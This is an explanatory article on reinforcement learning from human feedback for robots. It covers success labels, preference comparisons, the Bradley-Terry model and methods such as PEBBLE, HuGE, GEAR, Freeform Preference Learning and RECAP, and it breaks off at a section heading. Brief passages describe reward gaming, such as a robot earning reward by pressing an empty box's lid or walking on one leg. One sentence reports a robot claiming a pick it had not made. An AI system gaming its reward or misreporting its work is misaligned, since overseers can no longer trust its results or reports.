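# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Robots, and the Limits of Human Judgment in Deployment

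## Robots that learn from experience, and the human input they need

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a program by trial and error, using people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a scoring rule that an engineer writes in advance. Its best-known use is in chatbots. With robots, a person watches a machine fold shirts, assemble boxes or stock shelves and tells the training system how the work went. A robot that works all day can record every attempt, but a learning algorithm cannot separate the good attempts from the bad ones without some outside judgment.

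In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study by Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, a two-armed robot packs a phone box. Over two to three minutes it sets a phone case beside the open box, lays a manual on the case, puts a charging cable into its compartment, passes the charger from one gripper to the other in mid-air and tips it into its slot. It then packs the case and manual, slides the phone in and presses down the lid. The study's evaluation rules require every item to lie in its place and the box to close fully, so an attempt fails if one corner of the lid stays up by a few millimetres. No sensor on the robot detects a closed box. The policy works from three camera images and the positions of the joints and grippers. During training, a human operator decided whether each attempt had succeeded and entered one of two labels.

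### One attempt in the terms of reinforcement learning

A policy controls the arms. It is a program that has learned to map what the robot senses to what it does next. Here the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("Pack the phone.") and outputs robot actions. The model produces actions in chunks of thirty, which cover about one second of motion. Each action is sixteen numbers for the joints and grippers. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success, failure or a timeout. A typical phone-packing episode has about 3,500 recorded time steps.

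Reinforcement learning scores behaviour with a number called the reward, and training seeks a policy that collects as much reward per episode as possible. Success labels are easy to convert into rewards. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train one policy on 16 robots at once and give a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 at all other times. In *π*0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) subtract 1 for every time step before the last. The last step adds no penalty after a success and a large one after a failure, so the total reward favours speed as well as success.

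A label at the end of an episode leaves open which of the 3,500 steps deserved the credit or the blame. For that, many methods train a value function, a network that predicts from the present situation how well the rest of the episode will go. In the scheme of Amin and colleagues, the correct value at any moment of a successful episode is the number of steps still to go, with a minus sign in front (they then rescale it to lie between −1 and 0). The advantage of an action is how much better things turned out than the value function expected:

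advantage = reward over the next N steps + value after those steps − value before them

Suppose the robot is holding the lid and the value function predicts that the task will take another 300 steps, a value of −300. Thirty steps later, the lid sits squarely over the box and the value is −200. The robot has accumulated a time penalty of 30, so the advantage is −30 − 200 + 300 = 70, which means these movements saved about 70 steps compared with the prediction. If the lid had slipped and the value had dropped to −450, the advantage would have been −180. Both advantages depend on the success labels, because the value function was fitted to labelled episodes. If operators routinely label boxes with a raised corner as successes, the value function learns to assign a high value to boxes with a raised corner.

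### How a VLA model gets its training

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the training of VLA models into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining gives the network general competence before it is trained on a specific task. Amin and colleagues pretrained theirs on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and a variety of robots, and on images and text from the web. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to the target task. People demonstrate the task, and the network learns to reproduce their action in each recorded situation. Pure copying has a well-known weakness. A small error puts the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies at this stage succeeded in 36.3 percent of trials on average over five tasks.

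In the last stage, the robot practises. It attempts the task, and an algorithm uses the outcome of each attempt to update the policy so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Amin and colleagues run this as a loop of collecting labelled episodes, refitting the value function and retraining the policy, and they found that even one pass often brought a significant improvement. Practice can also take place in simulation, where *Qwen-VLA* (2026) ran its reinforcement learning with rewards for task success. The stages are not always so distinct. *Learning from Fleet Experience* adds a period between the demonstrations and the robots' independent practice in which people interrupt the robots and correct their mistakes. Its later updates imitate the robots' own successes without using a value function.

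Robots usually stop learning once they are deployed. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a position paper by Zhang and Deng (2026), describes current robot policies as having weights that stay frozen at deployment. The two fleet studies try to continue the last stage of training during deployment. A group of robots runs one shared policy, pools its episodes and receives the improved policy back. "Deployment" is a loose term here, since the phone-packing robots all stood at a single data-collection site, but the recordings resemble deployment data because they show a policy attempting its actual task and making mistakes.

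### Why a robot gets no score

The rules of chess determine who has won, and a unit test checks whether code returns the right output. Both checks are immediate and take almost no effort. By contrast, Murray (2025) writes in *Scaling Human Supervision for Robot Manipulation*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, that "the real world provides no automatic supervision".

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs simulated manipulation tasks with real ones, uses a program to judge success in simulation by testing fixed conditions. On the real robot, a human observer judges by eye, without precise thresholds. The observer accepted a wiped whiteboard if the writing looked gone overall, even where faint marks remained, and stopped charger-alignment trials once the alignment seemed adequate. A simulator stores the position of every object in a variable that a program can read,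 but no such record exists for objects on a real table.

Engineers can build a detector, such as a switch under the rim of the phone box that registers a closed lid. But the switch would not detect the cable, and the next task would need a different device. *TOPReward* (2026) describes handmade robot rewards as difficult to scale and brittle when conditions change, and notes that recent work on real robots, including that of Amin and colleagues, still depends on outcomes that people supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also warns that a stand-in for success can reward behaviour that usually accompanies the goal but has no worth in itself. For example, a robot rewarded for pressing on the lid could earn a high reward even if the box were empty.

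In Murray's work on warehouse picking, people often could not tell from a camera image whether a gripper inside a crowded bin had a secure grip. The robot therefore lifted and tugged the item slightly, without taking it out of the bin, and people judged the grasp from how things moved.

### What changes when RLHF moves from text to robots

Developers of language models had a similar problem, because no test settles whether an answer is helpful, and they used RLHF to get around it. The usual pipeline has three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output, often by choosing the better of two answers. Second, a separate network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with those choices, using a formula that links scores to the probability of a preference. Third, the language model, which is the policy here, trains to raise its score from the reward model. Kaufmann and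 colleagues point out that this division reduces the labelling needed, because the labelled samples train the reward model and the policy can go on learning from unlabelled ones. They also use the term RLHF broadly enough to include yes-or-no critiques, ratings and corrections, though not plain demonstrations. Robot studies often omit the reward model and train directly on the outcome of each episode.

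A data centre can generate a great many answers in the time one robot takes to pack one phone. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* each finished an episode about every four minutes. Scenes also need resetting between attempts. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly from an identical start, but a packed phone box has to be unpacked and its cases and cables put back before the robot can try again. Robot errors can also break things, whereas a language model's poor answer in training harms nobody. Murray lists damaged objects among the problems of learning to grasp in the real world, along with failures that are irreversible or hard to recover from.

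### Four kinds of human input

People do several kinds of work for a learning robot, and a claim that it needs "less human supervision" can refer to any of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, for instance, uses no new demonstrations or corrections in its last stage, but operators still label every episode and reset every scene.

In a *demonstration*, a person performs the task through the robot, by remote control or by guiding its arms by hand. This takes the most skill of any form of human input. Murray notes that remote control requires expertise and constant attention. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested six human operators at phone packing, and they still succeeded in only about three quarters of their 120 trials. Each demonstration lasts at least as long as the task, but it gives the learner an action to imitate at every time step, thousands per episode. A policy that learns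 from demonstrations alone will struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

An operator makes a *correction* while the robot is working. The operator sees an attempt going wrong, interrupts it (the takeover) and steers the robot out of trouble. The steering may be brief, but the operator has to watch for as long as the robot runs, and needs a demonstrator's skill plus a sense of when to step in. As with a demonstration, the learner receives actions to imitate, but these start in situations the policy's own errors led to. Corrections vary in quality. *Learning from Fleet Experience* discards the start of each takeover, where people hesitate or jerk the controls. Amin and colleagues observe that even experts cannot keep their interventions consistent, or use them to improve subtler aspects of performance such as overall speed.

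A *verdict* is a judgment of how well the robot behaved that doesn't show what it should have done. The success label is a one-bit verdict. A preference comparison picks the better of two recorded behaviours, and a rating places one behaviour on a scale, although different annotators tend to use the same scale differently. The judge has to recognise good work but need not be able to operate the robot, and can often work later from a recording. How long judging takes depends on the criterion. A glance may be enough to tell whether the box is shut. But the evaluation rules for phone packing also fail a robot that skips a step, takes the steps out of order or makes no progress for more than eight seconds. To apply those rules, the judge has to watch the whole attempt, even though a success label gives the learner only a yes or no and doesn't indicate what went wrong.

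A *reset* restores the objects and the robot so that another episode can begin. It gives the learner another chance to try but contains no information about behaviour. Putting a manual back on its rack takes little training, but someone has to be there in person to do it after every attempt. Resets are easy to confuse with verdicts because the same people often provide both. The operators in *Learning from Fleet Experience* entered labels, reset the tables and watched over safety, so their total hours are not a measure of labelling time alone.

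### The bottleneck claim

With these terms in place, the case for human verdicts as the scarce resource in robot learning comes down to four premises:

1. *Learning from deployment needs judgments.* Without them, an episode that ends with a crooked lid is as good a model to imitate as one that ends with a closed box.
2. *The world seldom supplies them.* Most physical tasks end in a state of affairs that somebody has to inspect, and no score comes with it.
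3. *People supply them at a limited rate.* Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, write of a "human bottleneck" in methods that keep a person on watch, where fatigue, delay and cost restrict how long and how widely robots can train.
4. *Machines cannot yet supply them unaided.* Models that judge recordings of robots exist, but *RoboReward* (2026), which introduces one, still takes a human labeller's reward as the ideal for comparison, and Zhang and Deng hold that no loop of learning from experience yet runs without a human.

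If all four hold, robots can improve from their own work only as fast as people can judge it. Others see different constraints. Murray names both resetting scenes and labelling as burdens of real-world training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* identifies the central constraint as the need for expert demonstrations and corrections, which its robots learn to do without, though they still rely on labels. The same study argues that collecting more successful episodes does not show which of them address the policy's current weaknesses, which would make informative data the scarce resource.

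## Learning from comparisons of two robot behaviours

How fast people can judge robot behaviour depends on the question they are asked. To rate, from 0 to 10, attempts at laying the manual on the phone case, an annotator needs a private scale and has to apply it consistently over hundreds of recordings. Whether a slow, straight placement gets a 6 or a 7 may depend on the recording just before it. In a preference comparison, the annotator only has to choose between that placement and another, such as a crooked one, and doesn't need a scale.

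Much of today's RLHF goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between two clips of behaviour. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them. They also tested learning from choices against learning from each clip's exact true reward, a score free of human inconsistency. Choices still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble fitting them. Neither format was consistently better on Atari games.

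### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model has to give a number to every time step, but the annotator has only said which of two clips was better. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 relates these numbers to the annotator's choices.

Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all time steps of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. Let P be the probability that a person prefers the first clip. The model assumes that the odds of this preference grow exponentially with the difference between the sums:

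P / (1 − P) = exp(R₁ − R₂)

Solving for P gives

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal sums give a probability of 50 percent, and each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per choice. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

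loss = −Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second. Christiano and colleagues set y to one half for a tie and discard pairs that the person calls incomparable.

Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for one clip and 1.0 for the other. The difference of 1.0 gives odds of 2.72 to 1, or a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first clip. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two sums is one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This is 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if they pick the second, so a choice that contradicts the model's prediction changes the model more.

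The sum inside the formula also spreads credit across the whole clip. A comparison doesn't record which moment decided the choice, but over many comparisons the model raises the reward for movements that recur in preferred clips and lowers it for those that recur in rejected ones.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward at every time step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so a sum of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. A model fitted to comparisons can therefore rank two half-packed boxes without indicating whether either attempt succeeded. Comparisons are useful early in training because, when every attempt fails, the success labels are all the same, but an annotator can still prefer the attempt that got further.

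People also misclick or misjudge, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that any answer was random. Without this allowance, one wrong answer on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps of RLHF at the same time. The policy kept training in the simulator while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all their choices so far. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

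On eight simulated robot tasks, most of them locomotion, 700 human choices between short clips brought the policies close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 choices on seven Atari games, the policies matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Q*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The evidence from people is limited, since each result with human feedback comes from a single run and one of the researchers supplied the answers on two of the robot tasks. Human answers were also compared with those of an oracle, a script that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. They were clearly better than the oracle's on one robot task, where the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On the others, they ranged from half as efficient to equally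 efficient.

These choices covered less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments. The reward model scored the rest, so the method is useful for robots that record more than anyone can watch. It can also teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or easily write a formula for. With 900 choices in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which few people could make it do by steering its joints.

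However, people had to keep comparing behaviours throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In the video game Pong, some policies then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A deployed robot whose behaviour keeps changing would need new comparisons for the same reason.

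Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost $25. Because these costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of answers further. Practice is an even greater burden for a physical robot, because the robot can practise only as fast as its arms can move and someone has to reset the table.

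### Getting more from each comparison

Later researchers tried to reach the same performance with fewer questions. The earlier method's reinforcement learning algorithms threw experience away after each update, partly because the reward model kept changing and old rewards went out of date. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps all the experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. If a new choice teaches the model that dragging an object is bad, every old recording of dragging loses reward, and the policy can learn from those recordings without the robot moving again or a person answering another question.

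PEBBLE also changes which behaviours people compare. An untrained robot twitches, which gives people little basis for preferring one clip to another. The robot therefore explores first, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those already in its memory. Once people start comparing clips, the algorithm favours pairs in which the reward model predicts that either clip is about equally likely to be preferred. Choosing pairs this way worked better than random selection on a simulated four-legged walker, but no better on two simpler robots.

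All of these results come from simulation, and in the benchmark runs a script with access to the true reward chose between the behaviours. With 1,400 of these choices, PEBBLE matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on three locomotion tasks. It also did so on six manipulation tasks. In some shorter demonstrations the researchers made the choices themselves, using 50 to teach a backflip and 200 to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. A handwritten reward had let that robot earn the full reward using only one leg.

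Manipulation tasks needed far more answers. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) put the number PEBBLE needed to learn to open a drawer at 25,000, which is more than a person could reasonably give. They therefore trained the reward model on other tasks first. A model that has learned to recognise progress with windows and drawers should need only a few answers about doors. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that give good predictions after a few training steps on a new task. After each round of questions, they reset the reward model to these weights and retrained it on all the answers so far.

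Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten simulated tasks and tested on six new ones. Their policies succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on almost all of the new tasks, with one twentieth of the choices that PEBBLE had used. With that few choices, PEBBLE learned nothing useful. A script again made the choices, however. In trials with people, the pairs that the algorithm rated most informative often looked identical to the annotators because they differed only slightly in joint positions. A script can separate such pairs because it compares two numbers, however close they are. Hejna and Sadigh had to add a skip button and mix in more randomly chosen pairs. Counts of scripted answers may therefore understate how many questions a person would have to face.

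They trained the policies only in simulation, then transferred them to a real Franka arm, which had to push a block to a goal position. The block ended up an average of 5.6 centimetres from the goal in one test and 18.8 in another, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 for PEBBLE.

### Crowds that guide a robot's exploration

In all of these methods the policy maximises a reward fitted to human choices, so a systematic mistake in those choices becomes part of its objective. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* with HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). They point out that a reward both defines good behaviour and guides the learner towards it, and they use human choices only for the guidance.

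Annotators see two still images of situations the robot has already reached, along with an image of the goal, and click on the one closer to the goal. A Bradley-Terry model turns the clicks into an estimate of how close each situation in memory is to the goal. The software then picks one of these situations at random, favouring those that seem close. The robot goes there using its current policy and tries random actions, which may take it somewhere new.

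The policy learns from the resulting recordings without any human judgment. Training treats whatever situation the robot ended up in as the goal, and the policy learns to imitate the actions that led there. A sock that lands in the wrong corner is still a correct example of how to move a sock to that corner. A wrong click can therefore waste the robot's time on a useless part of the table, but it cannot teach the policy anything false about how to reach a place. When Torne and colleagues added heavy noise to simulated answers, learning took longer but still succeeded. However, the method requires a task that an image can define, and a picture of the final scene doesn't show how quickly or gently the robot moved.

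The large crowd in this study consisted of 109 acquaintances of the research team in 13 countries. They judged a simulated kitchen task in which a robot arm had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet. They gave 2,678 answers, and a set of 30 took less than two minutes on average. The policy learned better from their answers than from those of a script, perhaps because people took more into account than the script's simple formula did.

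A single annotator judged each task on a physical robot, a small one-armed LoCoBot. Moving socks took about 130 answers over 20 to 30 hours of robot time (the paper gives both figures), and drawing the letter U took 150 answers over six hours. Both tasks began with five demonstrations and had an automatic reset.

Human verdicts may not be the scarce resource when training real robots. In a simulated navigation task, Torne and colleagues found that asking people more often meant more answers in total but less practice for the robot, while asking less often had the opposite effect. They conclude that it may be better to ask more often on real hardware, because the robot's practice runs are usually the bottleneck there.

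The same group then removed the resets in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023). In their method, GEAR, the robot alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to the start. Without resets, the robot may end up somewhere from which it can't reach a situation that looks close to the goal. GEAR therefore considers only intermediate targets that its past recordings suggest the policy can reach from there, and uses the human clicks to choose among them.

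The researchers tested GEAR on two physical robots, each with about ten demonstrations to start from. Over eight hours, a wheeled TurtleBot learned to navigate around obstacles in a living room, using 453 answers from 40 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl in one hour, using 200 answers from 22 annotators. If each answer took about four seconds, as in the HuGE kitchen, the TurtleBot's eight hours of practice needed only about half an hour of human judgment. The study compared GEAR with rival methods in simulation, where a script gave the answers.

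That is a very favourable ratio, but the tasks suit the method because they are easy to undo. A robot can drive back across a room or push a bowl back across a table, whereas unpacking a phone box is itself a difficult task. GEAR also relied on a vision system that reduced the scene to a few coordinates and needed considerable tuning. Balsells and colleagues call the feedback "impoverished", since each comparison supplies only one bit of information.

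### Comparing long tasks on real hardware

A VLA model that packs phones or sets tables raises difficulties that a rolling robot does not, including differences in the starting scene. If the charging cable lay beside its compartment in one attempt and under the manual in the other, the preferred attempt may only have had the luckier start. The clips of Christiano and colleagues also began from different situations, but the reward model averaged over hundreds of choices. With fewer comparisons, luck has more influence. Matching the two starts by hand would reduce this influence, but would make every reset slower and more exacting.

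Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a minimum length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Short clips therefore make better use of judging time. For the simulated runner or hopper, which repeats the same motion, any two seconds will do. In phone packing, one two-second clip might show the charger passing between the grippers and another the lid coming down, which gives the judge no sensible basis for preferring either. Comparing whole attempts avoids that mismatch, but at two to three minutes each, 700 side-by-side comparisons would take about 29 hours at normal speed, whereas the 700 answers in the 2017 study took less than one hour. Still images shown beside a goal, as in HuGE and GEAR, are quick to judge and easy to compare, but they don't show how the robot moved.

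A third difficulty is that asking which attempt was better overall requires the annotator to weigh speed against care and neatness, and the recorded answer does not show how they did so. Another annotator may weigh these qualities differently, and the same annotator may weigh them differently an hour later.

Developers of language models have a way to use comparisons without training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation puts the policy itself into the Bradley-Terry formula. In place of a sum of predicted rewards, each recorded attempt gets the score

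score = β × (log-probability of its actions under the current policy − log-probability under the starting policy)

where β is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Minimising the same loss as before makes the actions of the preferred attempt more probable relative to those of the rejected one. For a robot, the log-probabilities add up over all the actions of an episode, so one choice acts on the whole trajectory. This saves a network and works on stored recordings, but it does nothing about the ambiguity of an overall choice.

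Narrower questions can reduce that ambiguity. According to Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, GRAPE, a 2024 method for aligning robot policies with preferences, asks a vision-language model about specific substeps. Their study, from Stanford University and with the same first author as HuGE, instead asks human annotators a separate question about each quality of the behaviour.

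### Letting annotators name what they compare

In Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator watches two whole attempts side by side and compares them along several axes named in ordinary text, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. One attempt at serving toast might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers it safely in the robot's bare gripper. Choosing the better attempt overall is close to arbitrary, but the annotator can easily say that the first was more hygienic and the second did less damage to the toast.

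The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the camera images and a question of the form "What is the score for speed?" It produces one score for each attempt on each axis. Training computes a Bradley-Terry loss for each axis and sums the losses. Because the axis is part of the text input, the network can use the word associations it has already learned when scoring "fast" or "efficient", and no one has to fix a list of categories beforehand.

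The reward model first scores every recorded attempt on every axis, and the software rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The policy, a VLA model, then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores written into the instruction. It never maximises a combined reward. A clumsy attempt might have a smoothness score of −0.8 and a hygiene score of −2.1, and the policy learns to associate those scores with that kind of movement. At test time, an operator writes high scores into the instruction, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that received high scores in the recordings.

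Torne and colleagues tested the multi-axis method on a Franka arm, with four tasks and 20 trials per method on each task. They compared it with imitation learning on the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, and with the same pipeline trained on a single overall preference. Annotators judged several times as many pairs for the overall preference, to bring its total number of answers closer to the multi-axis method's.

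| Task | Pairs judged, several axes | Pairs judged, overall choice | Success: imitation plus own successes | Success: overall choice | Success: several axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 1,625 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 1,492 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 1,336 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 250 | 800 | 29% | 19% | 81% |
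| Average | | | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours the new method because it tests whether an operator can steer the policy to one of three bowls by changing the requested scores. The other policies could not accept requested scores, and they succeeded about one time in three, as expected by chance. Without this task, the average for several axes falls only slightly, to 73 percent, compared with 40 percent for imitation and 39 percent for the overall choice. With 20 trials per task, most individual figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points, but the gap on the toast task is far larger.

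In the toast task, the policy succeeded in one trial out of ten after training on nearly 1,500 choices of which behaviour was better overall. It succeeded in seven out of ten after training on a similar number of answers about named qualities, collected from a fifth as many pairs. The type of question annotators answered made more difference than the number of pairs they watched, which is evidence against treating all human judgments as equivalent and simply collecting more.

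There is less evidence for letting annotators invent axes than for using several axes. The researchers fixed the axes beforehand on three of the four physical tasks. Only the annotators for the toast task wrote their own, and they produced 41 different labels, of which the policy used five. The study also compares its method with the advantage-based training of Amin and colleagues, which learns from success labels, but gives figures for that comparison only in simulation. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order, where the starting data contained few full successes, the method using several axes succeeded 84 percent of the time and the advantage method 17 percent.

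Asking about several named axes saves time per answer, since the annotator watches a pair once and then answers several questions about it. Torne and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.85 times per answer. At that rate, a pair with five axes would take roughly 2.7 times as long as a single overall choice and yield five answers. The annotator still has to watch both attempts to the end, and somebody has to choose which scores to request when the robot is deployed. Requesting scores far above any in the recordings may require behaviour that the policy has never seen.

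## Learning from success and failure labels

A success label records whether an attempt achieved the task, which a preference comparison can't show because it only ranks two attempts. In some tasks, a sensor can supply the label instead of a person.

### Tasks that come with a check

Grasping is the best-known example. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a grasping policy on seven robot arms. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt, and 0 otherwise. To confirm the grasp, the robot dropped the object and software checked for differences between camera images, a test called background subtraction. The arms made more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks, and the final policy succeeded in 96 percent of its grasps on objects not used in training. Labelling the attempts by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken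 one person about 1,600 hours.

A height check works for almost any object, but only for one task. *MT-Opt* (2021) built on the same system to train several manipulation tasks at once, and each task needed its own definition of success. It used a visual success detector, a network that learned from video examples of the desired outcomes and from labelled earlier episodes. The detector gave each episode a 0 or 1 for every task based on the final camera image, so an attempt at one task could also count as a success at another. People no longer had to judge every attempt, but they had to supply the detector's examples.

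Some jobs outside the laboratory have checks as simple as the height test. A scanner can read the barcode of a picked item, and a scale can register that the item has landed in the tote, though neither would detect a crushed carton. No comparable instrument can check whether a shirt is neatly folded, because the shirt weighs the same and lies in the same place whether its collar is flat or crumpled. To evaluate laundry folding and their other tasks, Amin and colleagues had human raters judge each episode on several measures of quality, then combined those judgments into one success label.

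Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a June 2026 company post about training robots for factories and warehouses, shows how a manufacturer can build a reward around events that are easy to detect. The main reward is a single bit for task success, such as a completed pick. The system subtracts a penalty for common, easily detected errors, such as a failed grasp. It also ends the episode if the force at the robot's wrist crosses a safety threshold, so the robot can't earn any more reward. There is no bonus for speed because the algorithm discounts later rewards, which already makes a quick success worth more.

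In one of Humanoid's tasks, a robot picks steel bearing rings out of a bin and lays them on a conveyor. The company applied reinforcement learning only to the picking, which was the hard part and which it said "admits an automated reward". The post does not specify which sensor or program detects a completed pick. Such checks matter because in another task, handing items to a person, the failures included the robot reporting a pick it had not made.

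Even with dependable labels, a rising success rate does not prove that a policy is learning. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward climbed from about 0.6 to 0.75, but it rose just as much for a frozen copy of the starting policy, which the company had used for about a tenth of the episodes. The increase came from changed conditions around the robot, and training had contributed nothing. Researchers who compare this week's labels with last month's can mistake such changes for learning, whether people or sensors supply the labels.

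### One bit for minutes of action

A grasp lasts seconds, so the cause of a failure usually comes shortly before it. In longer tasks, the cause can come much earlier. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot making espresso that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket for the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot later struggles to lock it into the machine, and the attempt fails at that step because of the earlier grasp. The problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment.

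The simplest way to use these labels is to imitate the successful episodes and discard the rest. This copies every clumsy movement the robot recovered from. It also loses the useful parts of failed episodes, since an attempt that fails at the last step may contain a perfect grasp, a level scoop of coffee and a clean insertion.

As with comparisons, many labels together can reveal the effect of an awkward grip when a single label does not, because such grips will turn up more often in failed episodes than in successful ones. A value function fitted to all the recorded episodes captures this pattern.

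### From labels to advantages in RECAP

RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) is the method behind π\*0.6, the VLA model that Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. It starts with a batch of attempts, each labeled a success or a failure. Every attempt incurs time penalties, and those labeled failures incur a large additional penalty. Some tasks take longer than others, as folding a shirt does compared with making an espresso, so the researchers scale values to between −1 and 0 using each task's maximum episode length.

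The value function is a vision-language model, smaller than the policy, that receives the same camera images and instruction. It divides the range from −1 to 0 into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. During training, the software takes a recorded moment, adds up the rewards from there to the end of the episode, and finds the bin that contains the total. A cross-entropy loss then raises the probability that the network gives to this bin. To get a single value, the software averages over the bins:

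value = Σ (probability of the bin × value of the bin)

Suppose that, after an awkward grip on the portafilter, 70 percent of recorded attempts succeeded with 0.20 of the time scale remaining, and 30 percent failed and counted as −1. A well-trained network would give a value of 0.7 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.44. After a good grip, with 95 percent success and the same time remaining, the value would be −0.24. The network predicts a worse outcome as soon as the gripper closes at the wrong angle, long before the insertion fails.

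The value function learns from a mix of human demonstrations and episodes from older policies, so it estimates how well that mixture would do, and the latest policy may do better. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function, which can estimate the value of actions under a policy other than the one that collected the data, would be closer to ideal. They chose the simpler estimate because it was highly reliable.

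The next step is to compute advantages. Take a scale on which each time step costs 0.01. At some moment the value is −0.40, which corresponds to a prediction of 40 more steps. Ten steps later, the value is −0.55. The advantage of what the robot did in between is

advantage = −0.10 − 0.55 + 0.40 = −0.25

If everything had gone as predicted, the value would have risen to −0.30 and the advantage would have been zero. Instead, the robot used ten steps and ended up further from success. RECAP marks these actions as bad even if the robot recovered and the operator labelled the whole episode a success. It can also mark a good grasp as good within a failed episode. The real robots receive 50 commands per second, and the method compares moments 50 steps apart, so each advantage covers about one second of movement.

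An action counts as good only if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task, not just zero. The researchers chose thresholds that about 30 percent of the demonstrations passed in pretraining and, generally, 40 percent of the robot's own attempts passed in later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to 10 percent so that only the most efficient movements counted as improvements, because the policy already succeeded reliably but was slow. Since the threshold is relative, a "good" action is one that was good compared with the rest of the recordings, which may not be very good early in training.

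### A policy that takes the advantage as an input

Like Freeform Preference Learning, RECAP trains the policy by imitation on all the data, good and bad, with a grade in the text input. RECAP grades each action individually, as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the action passed the threshold. When the robot is running, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive".

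Suppose the robot grips a handle from the left in 80 percent of the recordings, and a quarter of these grips pass the threshold. In the other 20 percent it grips from the right, and three quarters of these pass. Passing grips from the left make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent of all recordings, and passing grips from the right make up 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 percent. Grips from the right are therefore 15/35, or about 43 percent, of the positive examples. A policy that receives "Advantage: positive" will grip from the right about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the recordings. This grip will then be more common in the new episodes the policy collects, and another round can shift the balance further.

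The software can also exaggerate the shift at the time of use:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability given "positive" / old probability)^β

With β = 1, this is the policy just described. With β = 2, the share of right-hand grips in the example rises to 69 percent. Training makes this possible by leaving out the advantage text 30 percent of the time, so the network also learns the old probabilities. Amin and colleagues used β = 1 by default because high values can make the robot move too aggressively.

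Each round of retraining starts the value function and the policy from their pretrained weights rather than the previous round's, which helped prevent gradual drift.

### Why the method avoids policy gradients

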